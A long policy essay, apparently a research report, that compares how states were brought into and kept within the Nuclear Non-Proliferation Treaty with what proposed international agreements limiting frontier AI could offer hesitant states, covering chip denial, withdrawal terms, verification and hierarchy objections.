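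Sukin also thinks Gibbons gives other countries too little credit, citing research by J. Luis Rodríguez that Mexico's leadership made the bargain more attractive to non-nuclear states. The United States could hardly have argued for disarmament as credibly as Mexico did.

### What threatened sanctions can explain

Nicholas Miller of Brown University studies a different decision, whether to start a nuclear weapons programme. He notes that nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that American sanctions caused this decline. The threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting programmes since the late 1970s, although sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way.

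Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions works if it is credible and the country depends on the United States for trade, aid or troops. Congress made the threat credible by passing laws that required sanctions, and the government made it credible by imposing them. The successes are hard to see, as O'Mahoney also points out about trade threats, because a dependent country that expects sanctions never starts a nuclear weapons programme.

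This could explain some decisions to join the treaty, because a government that has ruled out a bomb gives up little by signing. But Miller dates the credible threat to the late 1970s, by which time Italy, South Korea and Japan had already ratified. Nuclear suppliers also tightened their rules at about the same time, and Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, notes that the two effects are difficult to separate.

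Coe disputes Miller's view that inducements work less well than sanctions. A sanction makes pursuing the bomb less attractive and an inducement makes giving it up more attractive, so both should work if they are large and credible enough. Verdier's inequality implies the same, since a unit of reward counts for as much as a unit of penalty. Ukraine, which was given fuel and money in return for giving up its nuclear weapons, is evidence for Coe's view.

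### Did the sponsors always want it equally?

Verdier assumes that the superpowers valued non-proliferation about equally throughout. Nuti and Roehrlich think scholars have exaggerated how consistent American policy was, and Nuti finds that the United States put more urgent strategic aims ahead of non-proliferation when they clashed.

In the model, sponsors who care less about membership offer fewer states inducements to join. A state could therefore end up outside the treaty partly because its case came up when sponsors cared less. Pakistan, for example, faced much less American pressure after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

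## Did states that joined under pressure keep their word?

Outside pressure mattered as much after joining as before for members that still wanted a bomb. Verdier's model predicts that pressure brings in members with more to gain by cheating, and South Korea fits that prediction. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards a bomb while they were members, and stopped only when the United States threatened something they needed more. But West Germany, Japan and Italy had also joined reluctantly, and they kept to the treaty.

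### American pressure on Seoul and Taipei

In 1975, the year it ratified the treaty, South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. The treaty allowed the purchase, because members may separate plutonium if inspectors can account for it. But the plutonium could have gone to President Park's secret weapons programme. In June, two months after ratification, Park told the American columnist Robert Novak that South Korea would build a bomb if it lost American nuclear protection.

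The treaty allowed South Korea to buy the French plant, so American officials used the alliance to stop the purchase. They warned that it would endanger American loans and nuclear cooperation. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976 but continued its weapons work. That May Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the whole relationship if the work did not stop. President Park suspended the programme in December.

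South Korean interest in a bomb revived in 1977, when President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops. He shelved the plan two years later. In 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA. Neither experiment made nearly enough for a weapon. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council.

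Taiwan ratified in January 1970. After it lost China's seat at the United Nations the next year, IAEA inspectors continued their visits under an arrangement involving the United States. Taiwan also had a Canadian research reactor like India's. The United States had to intervene at least three times:

- In September 1976, after signs of secret reprocessing work, Taiwan promised Washington that it would not reprocess fuel.
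- In 1977 the Americans decided that the promise was not enough and made Taiwan shut the reactor down for a time and dismantle its reprocessing equipment.
- In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence that weapons work had continued. Washington then had the reactor closed for good.

Taiwan backed down each time because it relied on the United States for arms and for the fuel in its power stations. Washington could cite the treaty, and some of its evidence came from inspections. It would probably have objected even without the treaty, since a Taiwanese bomb might have provoked a Chinese attack.

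### When membership was cover

North Korea wanted nuclear power stations, and the Soviet Union agreed to supply them if North Korea joined the treaty. It joined in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within eighteen months. The IAEA first sent it the wrong model text, which caused a delay. North Korea then refused to sign the agreement while American nuclear weapons remained in South Korea. President George H. W. Bush withdrew them in 1991, and North Korea signed the agreement in January 1992, six years after joining the treaty.

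North Korea had used those years to run a reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium and to build a plant to separate it. By the time inspections began, the Soviet Union had collapsed without delivering the power stations that were North Korea's reward for joining.

Soon after inspections began, samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in March, then suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

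North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty and argued that it needed to wait only one more day, because it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993. The Security Council did not punish it for leaving. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The Soviet condition got North Korea to sign the treaty, but the government kept pursuing a bomb. The signature still had some value, because the obligation to declare all its nuclear material allowed inspectors to catch North Korea.

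Iraq and Libya also cheated as members. Iraq, which had joined in 1969 without much persuasion, hid its bomb programme from inspectors who regularly visited its declared sites. Libya ratified in 1975, later bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and gave up its programme in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Both could present themselves as members in good standing while buying equipment abroad. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

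### What kept Bonn, Tokyo and Rome in

West Germany, Japan and Italy obeyed a treaty whose terms they had helped to shape. They had secured inspections that their industries could accept, and they were still allied with the United States, which reduced their need for a bomb. Leaving the treaty would have put that alliance and their fuel imports at risk. Germany again renounced nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunify.

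Complying also restricted them less than their conservatives had feared, because the treaty forbids building a bomb but doesn't forbid having the ability to build one. Japan has more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium under inspection, most of it stored in Britain and France. It has therefore kept much of the weapons option that opponents of ratification wanted to preserve.

West Germany's record as an exporter is worse. In the late 1980s, the government in Bonn failed to prevent German engineers and companies from helping Iraq with its centrifuges.

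### Measuring the treaty's effect

These cases cannot show whether the treaty itself restrained anyone, because a member that never sought a bomb might not have sought one without the treaty. Simply comparing members with outsiders doesn't solve this problem, because states with no interest in nuclear weapons join most readily, so members would look more restrained even if the treaty did nothing.

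Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Nobody can directly observe how willing a government is to accept such a commitment, so they estimated it from the other international treaties each state had joined, much as political scientists place legislators on a scale based on their votes. After accounting for these estimates, they found that states that had ratified the non-proliferation treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than states that had not.

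This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but it depends on how well a state's general willingness to join treaties indicates its interest in a bomb. A government could dislike treaties without wanting nuclear weapons, or sign many treaties while secretly wanting a bomb. Fewer than twenty states have seriously pursued a bomb since 1945, and researchers disagree about when some of those programmes began and ended, so a few cases can greatly affect the results.

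There are also rival explanations. Etel Solingen argued in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment have their own reasons to avoid a bomb, which could explain both why their states join the treaty and why they comply. The American sanctions that Nicholas Miller studies could have produced a similar pattern from the late 1970s on.

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their result is an average over all members, most of which needed little persuading, so it is weaker evidence of how ratification affected a government like Park's.

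### Iran: a member without inspections

Iran joined the treaty willingly but was later found in breach of its safeguards obligations. The IAEA's board made that finding in June 2025 because Iran would not cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press story. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran says its programme has always been peaceful.

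Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites the same month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, and that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The dates that follow come mainly from Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) and, for July, Sputnik's *伊朗尚未决定退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026).

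| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran again |
| 8 April | Ceasefire |
| 22 May | The treaty's review conference ends without agreement |
| 18 June | Iran and the United States sign a memorandum on ending the war, with 60 days to negotiate on Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions |
| 8 July | President Trump says the June agreement no longer holds, and American strikes resume |
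| 17 August | The period for negotiations ends without a deal |
| 9 September | The IAEA's board votes to report Iran to the Security Council |

Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors no longer know where the uranium is or what condition it is in. In the quarter before the board met in November 2026, they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran has also never let them see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

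Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that Grossi saw no technical obstacle. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which seemed to confirm that the obstacle was political, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

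The board's September vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. When the board last reported Iran to the Security Council, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China say the referral has no legal basis, and either can veto a response.

### Should Iran leave?

In Sputnik's *بقائی* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, says that Iran has fully kept its obligations since 1970 and was attacked anyway. The IAEA's findings contradict his claim that Iran kept its obligations. But American intelligence had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, and the sites attacked included some under IAEA safeguards. A government considering membership could reasonably conclude that accepting inspections does not protect it from attack.

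Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the security council secretary, said that month that Iran still followed a decree by its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, forbidding nuclear weapons. By November he was suggesting Iran could leave the treaty if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). On 23 November Baghaei said the ministry had received no decision to withdraw and Iran remained committed to the treaty, according to Vesti.az's *Багаи*. Iran was still a party in early December, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it was ready to negotiate if the United States was sincere.

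Threatening to leave the treaty is probably more useful to Iran than leaving. The threat gives it something to trade in negotiations, while withdrawal would strengthen the case for further attacks and embarrass Russia and China, which have defended it as a member. Staying in also restricts Iran less than it used to, because inspectors are shut out of the most important sites.

### The deadlock in New York

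The treaty's members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review how it was working. The final document needs consensus, so a few states can block it. On the first day, the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial role.

The main dispute was over paragraph 15 of the final draft, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping this language, diplomats told the Arms Control Association (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to accept being named in the draft, and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities.

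The paragraph mostly repeated what Article II already requires of Iran while it is a member, but the word "never" went further, because Article X allows members to leave. By accepting the paragraph, Iran would have agreed to be singled out for criticism by a country that had just bombed it. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward for adoption. He said other sections had caused difficulties too, but called paragraph 15 a very important reason for the failure.

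The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that such conferences should not focus on regional issues, since these also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. Viet called the third failure disastrous. Members have the same legal duties without a final document, but they have now gone sixteen years without agreeing on how to carry them out.

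### Allies discuss leaving

South Korea's debate about leaving the treaty is about whether American protection will last, as it was under Park. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April the United States promised South Korea a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the treaty. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has also said South Korea will keep to it.

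The American political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in *Should South Korea build its own nuclear bomb?* (2021) that South Korea could legally leave the treaty, because North Korea's arsenal is the kind of extraordinary event that Article X describes. Their legal case is good, but other countries could still stop selling South Korea nuclear fuel, and it exports far too much to ignore sanctions.

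South Korean voters seem to weigh these consequences when pollsters mention them. In several surveys, about 70 per cent have supported their country having its own nuclear weapons. But in a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research institute, support fell from about 60 per cent to under 40 per cent when respondents were asked to consider consequences such as sanctions or the end of the alliance.

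European allies have mostly looked for more protection within the treaty. In March 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, proposed talks with France and Britain about sharing nuclear protection. That month Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should consider options involving nuclear weapons. Germany can host other partners' weapons as it has hosted American ones, but only if it never controls them itself. South Korea has no nuclear-armed neighbour that could protect it in America's place, so it would have fewer reasons to stay in the treaty if it lost confidence in Washington.

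## What do proposed AI treaties offer hesitant states?

In early December 2026, no binding treaty limited frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hopes for any global approach to AI safety depended on the United States and China, and each saw the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both described the talks as an exchange of views.

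So far, the terms on which a state might join an AI treaty exist only in researchers' proposals. Three of these are fairly specific about members and outsiders:

- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. A new international agency would set safety rules, and members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that followed them.
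- Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that would certify whether each country regulates AI properly. Members would restrict trade with uncertified countries.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a full draft treaty. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely.

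| | Secure Chips Agreement | Certification plan | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member gives up | Freedom to regulate frontier AI as it likes; it must also track its advanced chips | The same freedom, and possibly trade with uncertified states | Large training runs, some AI research and unmonitored clusters of chips |
| A member gets | Advanced chips in quantity | Open trade in AI products and chips, and help with monitoring | Chips under monitoring, current AI systems, and some assurance that nobody is building superintelligence |
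| An outsider faces | No large purchases of advanced chips | Import bans on products that rely on its AI, and limits on chip sales to it | Denial of chips and chip-making equipment, possible sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |

### Chips and trade

Belfield modelled the Secure Chips Agreement on the export rule in Article III of the NPT. The export ban on outsiders would be narrow, covering fewer than one in 400,000 chips. It could still hurt an excluded state, which could not stockpile enough chips to stay competitive because advanced chips go out of date within a few years at most. The ban would end once the state complied. Belfield thought the agency would probably start as a club of American allies without China.

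The certification plan would let members restrict an uncertified country's exports as well as its imports. NPT members limited what they sold to outsiders, but they did not refuse to buy goods that outsiders had made with nuclear power. Under this plan, members could refuse any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. That could matter even to a state that makes its own chips, if it wants to export.

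Trager and colleagues would also let the organisation make enforcement a condition of certification, so each member would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments usually have to decide to punish an outsider, and each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply unless members acted together to prevent it. However, such a strict agreement would be harder to launch, and if one major market left, others might follow.

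Some of the plan's terms address objections that governments raised against the NPT. National regulators would deal with AI companies, and the international body would check only the regulators, so foreign inspectors would have less chance to learn trade secrets. West Germany and Japan had to negotiate for years to get similar protection. Countries that could not afford to monitor companies could ask the international body to do it. The plan excludes military AI, which makes it easier to accept but means it would not reassure a state worried about a rival's army.

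### A treaty that binds the leaders too

The draft superintelligence agreement demands much more. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. Anyone who owns more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in declared and monitored facilities. Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence.

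Researchers disagree widely about where to set such limits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Proposals also differ on what a threshold should trigger. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring developers to have a licence at 10²⁴ operations, whereas the draft agreement would ban training at that point.

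In return, members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and keep using existing models. The coalition's technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Ordinary members would not pay for the regular budget, which the states on the executive council would fund. Scher and colleagues mention security as another possible inducement, but the draft has no article on it.

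Unlike the nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, the United States and China would accept the same limits as everyone else. But they would have far more power over the rules, because they would be the only initial members of the executive council, which could amend the agreement without other members' consent. Each would also have a veto on the council. A state that joined could not know what it might later have to accept. The NPT's strict amendment rule protected its members from this uncertainty.

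Outsiders' requests for AI chips or the machines to make them would be refused by default. Members would need permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips through the cloud, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too. If an outsider appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members that broke the agreement would face the same measures.

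These threats give a state a reason to avoid dangerous AI work, whether or not it joins the treaty. For a country that plans no such work, losing access to chips is the more relevant penalty.

### What would members share?

All three proposals offer some share in AI's benefits, but they cover this much less than restrictions. Trager and colleagues would have their organisation, or a separate one, share safe AI technology and broaden access to it. Belfield would have the new agency promote research and access as well as safety, a dual role like the IAEA's. Scher and colleagues would offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

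None of these proposals sets an amount, a price or a deadline, so a government that doubted the NPT's promise of nuclear technology in 1968 would have as much reason to doubt them.

Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would go further and create an international laboratory, the only body allowed to develop AI above a certain threshold. Members could in principle share in the most advanced models, though they would depend on the laboratory's owners to honour that arrangement. Belfield also suggests a joint frontier project, but only for the United States and its allies.

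Control over the rules could give states a firmer claim to a share of the benefits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, consider AI chips with built-in security processors that enforce an agreed set of rules. The rules would expire unless enough designated states, called approvers, renewed them. A group of approvers could withhold renewal until the others agreed to share the benefits fairly. They could also use this power to hold the whole system hostage. States that were not approvers would lack this power.

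### The leader's choice

Access to chips is a weak inducement for a country that already leads in AI. It would join only if an agreement looked better than continuing to race. Aarne and Petrie model this choice for two rival powers, using three quantities:

- V is the value of winning the race, on a scale where an equal agreement that both sides keep is worth 1.
- x is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe.
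- p is the leader's chance of winning the race.

Losing and catastrophe both count as 0, so racing is worth V × (1 − x) × p to the leader. The leader joins the treaty if this value is below 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The value of winning is a judgement. It might be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources without limit, and close to 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they had. The 10 per cent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that the risk would be higher in a race without any coordination. With these values, the leader joins if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent.

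They then argue that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance might join, given plausible values for the other two quantities, but they do not say which values. Those in their main example do not work, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, slightly more than the agreement is worth. Fairly small changes reverse the result:

| Value of winning (V) | Chance of catastrophe (x) | Value of racing with an 80 per cent chance of winning | Does the leader join? |
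|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 per cent | 1.08 | No |
| 1.5 | 20 per cent | 0.96 | Yes |
| 1.3 | 10 per cent | 0.94 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 1.44 | No |
| 2 | 40 per cent | 0.96 | Yes |

If winning is worth 1.5, the leader joins once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 17 per cent. If that chance stays at 10 per cent, the leader joins once winning is worth less than about 1.39. Even a leader certain of winning would join if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 − 1/V, or one in three when V is 1.5. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

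The country that is behind can also change the result by offering concessions. When the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1, so the concessions must be worth more than 0.08. The laggard has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27, to it, compared with 1 for the agreement. If the laggard loses as much from each concession as the leader gains, any package worth between 0.08 and 0.73 leaves both better off than racing. Aarne and Petrie do not say what the laggard might offer, but commercial terms or extra inspections seem possible.

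The model probably makes joining look too attractive, as the paper partly acknowledges. A government would presumably rather lose to a human rival than see AI destroy everyone, so the model should assign losing a value above 0, which would raise the value of racing.

It also leaves out most of the states that a treaty would need to recruit. A country with no chance of winning gains nothing from racing, but it could stay outside the treaty, build nothing dangerous and still benefit from the restraint of others. The calculation implies that such a country should accept almost any agreement, when its decision would depend on the chips, trade and shared benefits it would get by joining.

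### The right to leave

A government may also be more willing to join an agreement if it can leave later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that this matters especially for AI, because a state's view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other areas of policy. States are more likely to break an agreement that leaves too little room for such changes. Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set out the conditions under which it would end altogether.

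Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have accepted a limit on training computation, while a few weaker AI powers stay out. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

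A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, as in the NPT, by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of obtaining that many chips, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

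The draft superintelligence agreement makes leaving much harder. It has no time limit and requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face attack if it seemed to be building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues want to prevent a state from joining, building up a chip industry with the other members' help, and then leaving to use it. North Korea used its years in the NPT in a similar way. But a country that already has a chip industry would put it at risk by joining. Finke's terms would be easier to accept, but members would be less sure that their rivals would stay, and AI companies could spend the final months preparing to resume the race.

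A hesitant government might not trust a five-year limit, because the NPT was extended indefinitely after its initial 25 years. Finke's version offers more protection because an extension would need the members' agreement, whereas a majority was enough to extend the NPT. But Finke also suggests that a smaller group of members could decide whether to relax the limit if unanimity seemed unlikely.

### The hierarchy objection

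The main objection to these clubs is that they would make a technological hierarchy permanent. The few countries that control the best chips and models would set the terms on which everyone else could have them. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the Secure Chips Agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have the NPT. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, for example, buy many advanced chips and might resent losing access because they had not adopted rules written by other countries.

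Belfield replies that the hierarchy already exists. American export controls affect the whole world market, and in 2024 Belfield expected them to last. The controls deny China advanced chips, whereas the agreement would let it regain access by accepting checks. This is a good argument to a country that the controls already exclude, but it gives little reason to join to one that can still buy chips and would face a new condition.

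Trager and colleagues would put countries without frontier AI on the organisation's board, along with technical experts and civil society groups. But they accept that powerful states may refuse to join without extra influence, such as permanent seats or weighted votes, even if granting it makes the organisation somewhat less fair. The IAEA made a similar compromise by guaranteeing board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

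Scher and colleagues defend the dominance of the United States and China as a reflection of their actual power, and argue that a small council can act faster. The council could admit more members and invite other states to its discussions without giving them a vote. Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative would concentrate power far more, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

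That is a strong reason to want some agreement, but it doesn't justify giving two countries control over the amendments. The equal limits on training better answer the objection that the treaty creates a hierarchy, since no member could build superintelligence while the others held back. But the companies that lead today would keep their existing models, and countries without any would have to catch up under the new limits.

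## What would an accession campaign for an AI treaty need?

Governments would resent that hierarchy to different degrees because they would give up different things by joining. The table covers the four groups of states that matter most to an AI treaty. Its reasons for each group's reluctance are inferences from what the group buys and sells, since no government has yet had the chance to refuse a binding limit on frontier AI.

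| Group | Examples | Likely reason for reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States, China | Each gives up a chance of winning and doubts that the other will comply |
| Chip and equipment suppliers | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation |
| Hosts of large data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | Lost investment, and foreign control over computers on their territory |
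| Possible shelters for evasion | Any state with spare electricity and few inspectors | Income from developers who want to avoid the rules |

The United States also belongs among the suppliers, because American companies design most of the best AI chips. Taiwan's factories make most of those chips, but China claims the island and would object if it joined the treaty as a state. An arrangement like the one that kept IAEA inspectors in Taiwan after 1971 might cover chip factories, if China tolerated it again.

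States where a data centre might be hidden would probably sign readily, since few of them could build frontier AI themselves. But their signing would achieve little unless they also had officials able to find such a data centre.

### Promises, inspectors and allies

Resolution 255's promise of help against a nuclear attack apparently brought nobody into the NPT. A promise of help against an AI attack would be vaguer, because victims of a cyberattack may not know who carried it out or whether an AI system was involved. Promises of restraint between the leaders are also hard to check. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. But an outsider watching a missile launch could not tell whether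 a person had approved it.

A promise not to attack inspected data centres would be more useful. A government that declares its data centres gives other countries a list of targets, and the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites showed that inspections do not protect a site from attack. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The sponsors of an AI treaty could offer members a similar promise about data centres, although many governments would doubt it after the bombing in Iran.

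Tailored inspection terms would only partly carry over to an AI treaty. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium without learning how a plant works, but in AI, the evidence inspectors need may itself be a trade secret. The evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published its main conclusions without restriction, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence, saying that it could help other developers.

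That arrangement might satisfy a government overseeing its own companies, but it would satisfy a rival government such as China much less. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so China would have to trust the inspectors' judgement as well as their honesty.

Auditors could count chips without learning much about a developer's work. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about what it is doing. But chip counts cannot show whether a developer has found a way to do more with the same chips. Testing the finished models does not solve this problem, since Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI safety institute has said such tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

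Alliance pressure would probably work best on the chip suppliers. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all rely on the United States for protection, and none of them leads in frontier AI. In the nuclear campaign, the United States put this pressure on allies that might have built a bomb. If an AI treaty also bound the leaders, the United States and China, they would have the most to give up and would also be its likely sponsors. No country has the leverage over either of them that the United States had over South Korea.

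Bringing rivals into a treaty in pairs would work in fewer cases than Argentina and Brazil's success suggests, because those two had little to fear from each other or from anyone else. A regional AI agreement would leave its members exposed to developers elsewhere, much as a nuclear agreement with Pakistan would have left India exposed to China. Pairing looks more promising for commercial competitors. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both want to host data centres, and each might accept rules that would lose it business if the other accepted them on the same day.

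The sponsors would also have to avoid repeating what Nixon and Kissinger did to Japan's ratification. So far their signals are mixed. In September the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would begin by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI the same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that American labs needed to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports. Washington can compete and negotiate at the same time, but a hesitant government would find it hard to tell which mattered more. Washington also hasn't said that China could regain access to the best chips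 by accepting limits, an offer that would turn the export controls into an inducement to join.

### How long would chip denial work?

Most proposals for an AI treaty depend on conditional supply, and chips look better suited to it than nuclear fuel was. Belfield notes that each of the goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Nuclear exporters did not agree on full-scope safeguards until 1992, but fewer governments would have to agree on a rule for chips.

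There is good evidence that denying a country AI hardware still holds it back. The research group Epoch AI compares Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, with Nvidia, the American market leader. It estimates that Nvidia's supply of the fast memory used in AI chips will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows over the same period, from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios suggests that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

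China needs chips, but it may not make concessions to get them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, because three million of them would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington does license the H200, but Bessent said that few Chinese orders had come in because China was trying to build its own supply. He had an interest in playing down the sales, but if he was right, China was acting as South Africa did when it chose to make its own nuclear fuel after it had reason to distrust its supplier.

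Chip smuggling on a scale too small to win a race against the leading AI developers could still wreck a treaty that sets a low limit on unmonitored chips. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is modest beside the budget of a leading developer such as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the draft superintelligence agreement would let nobody keep more than about $500,000 worth of chips unmonitored, and $3 billion is about 6,000 times that.

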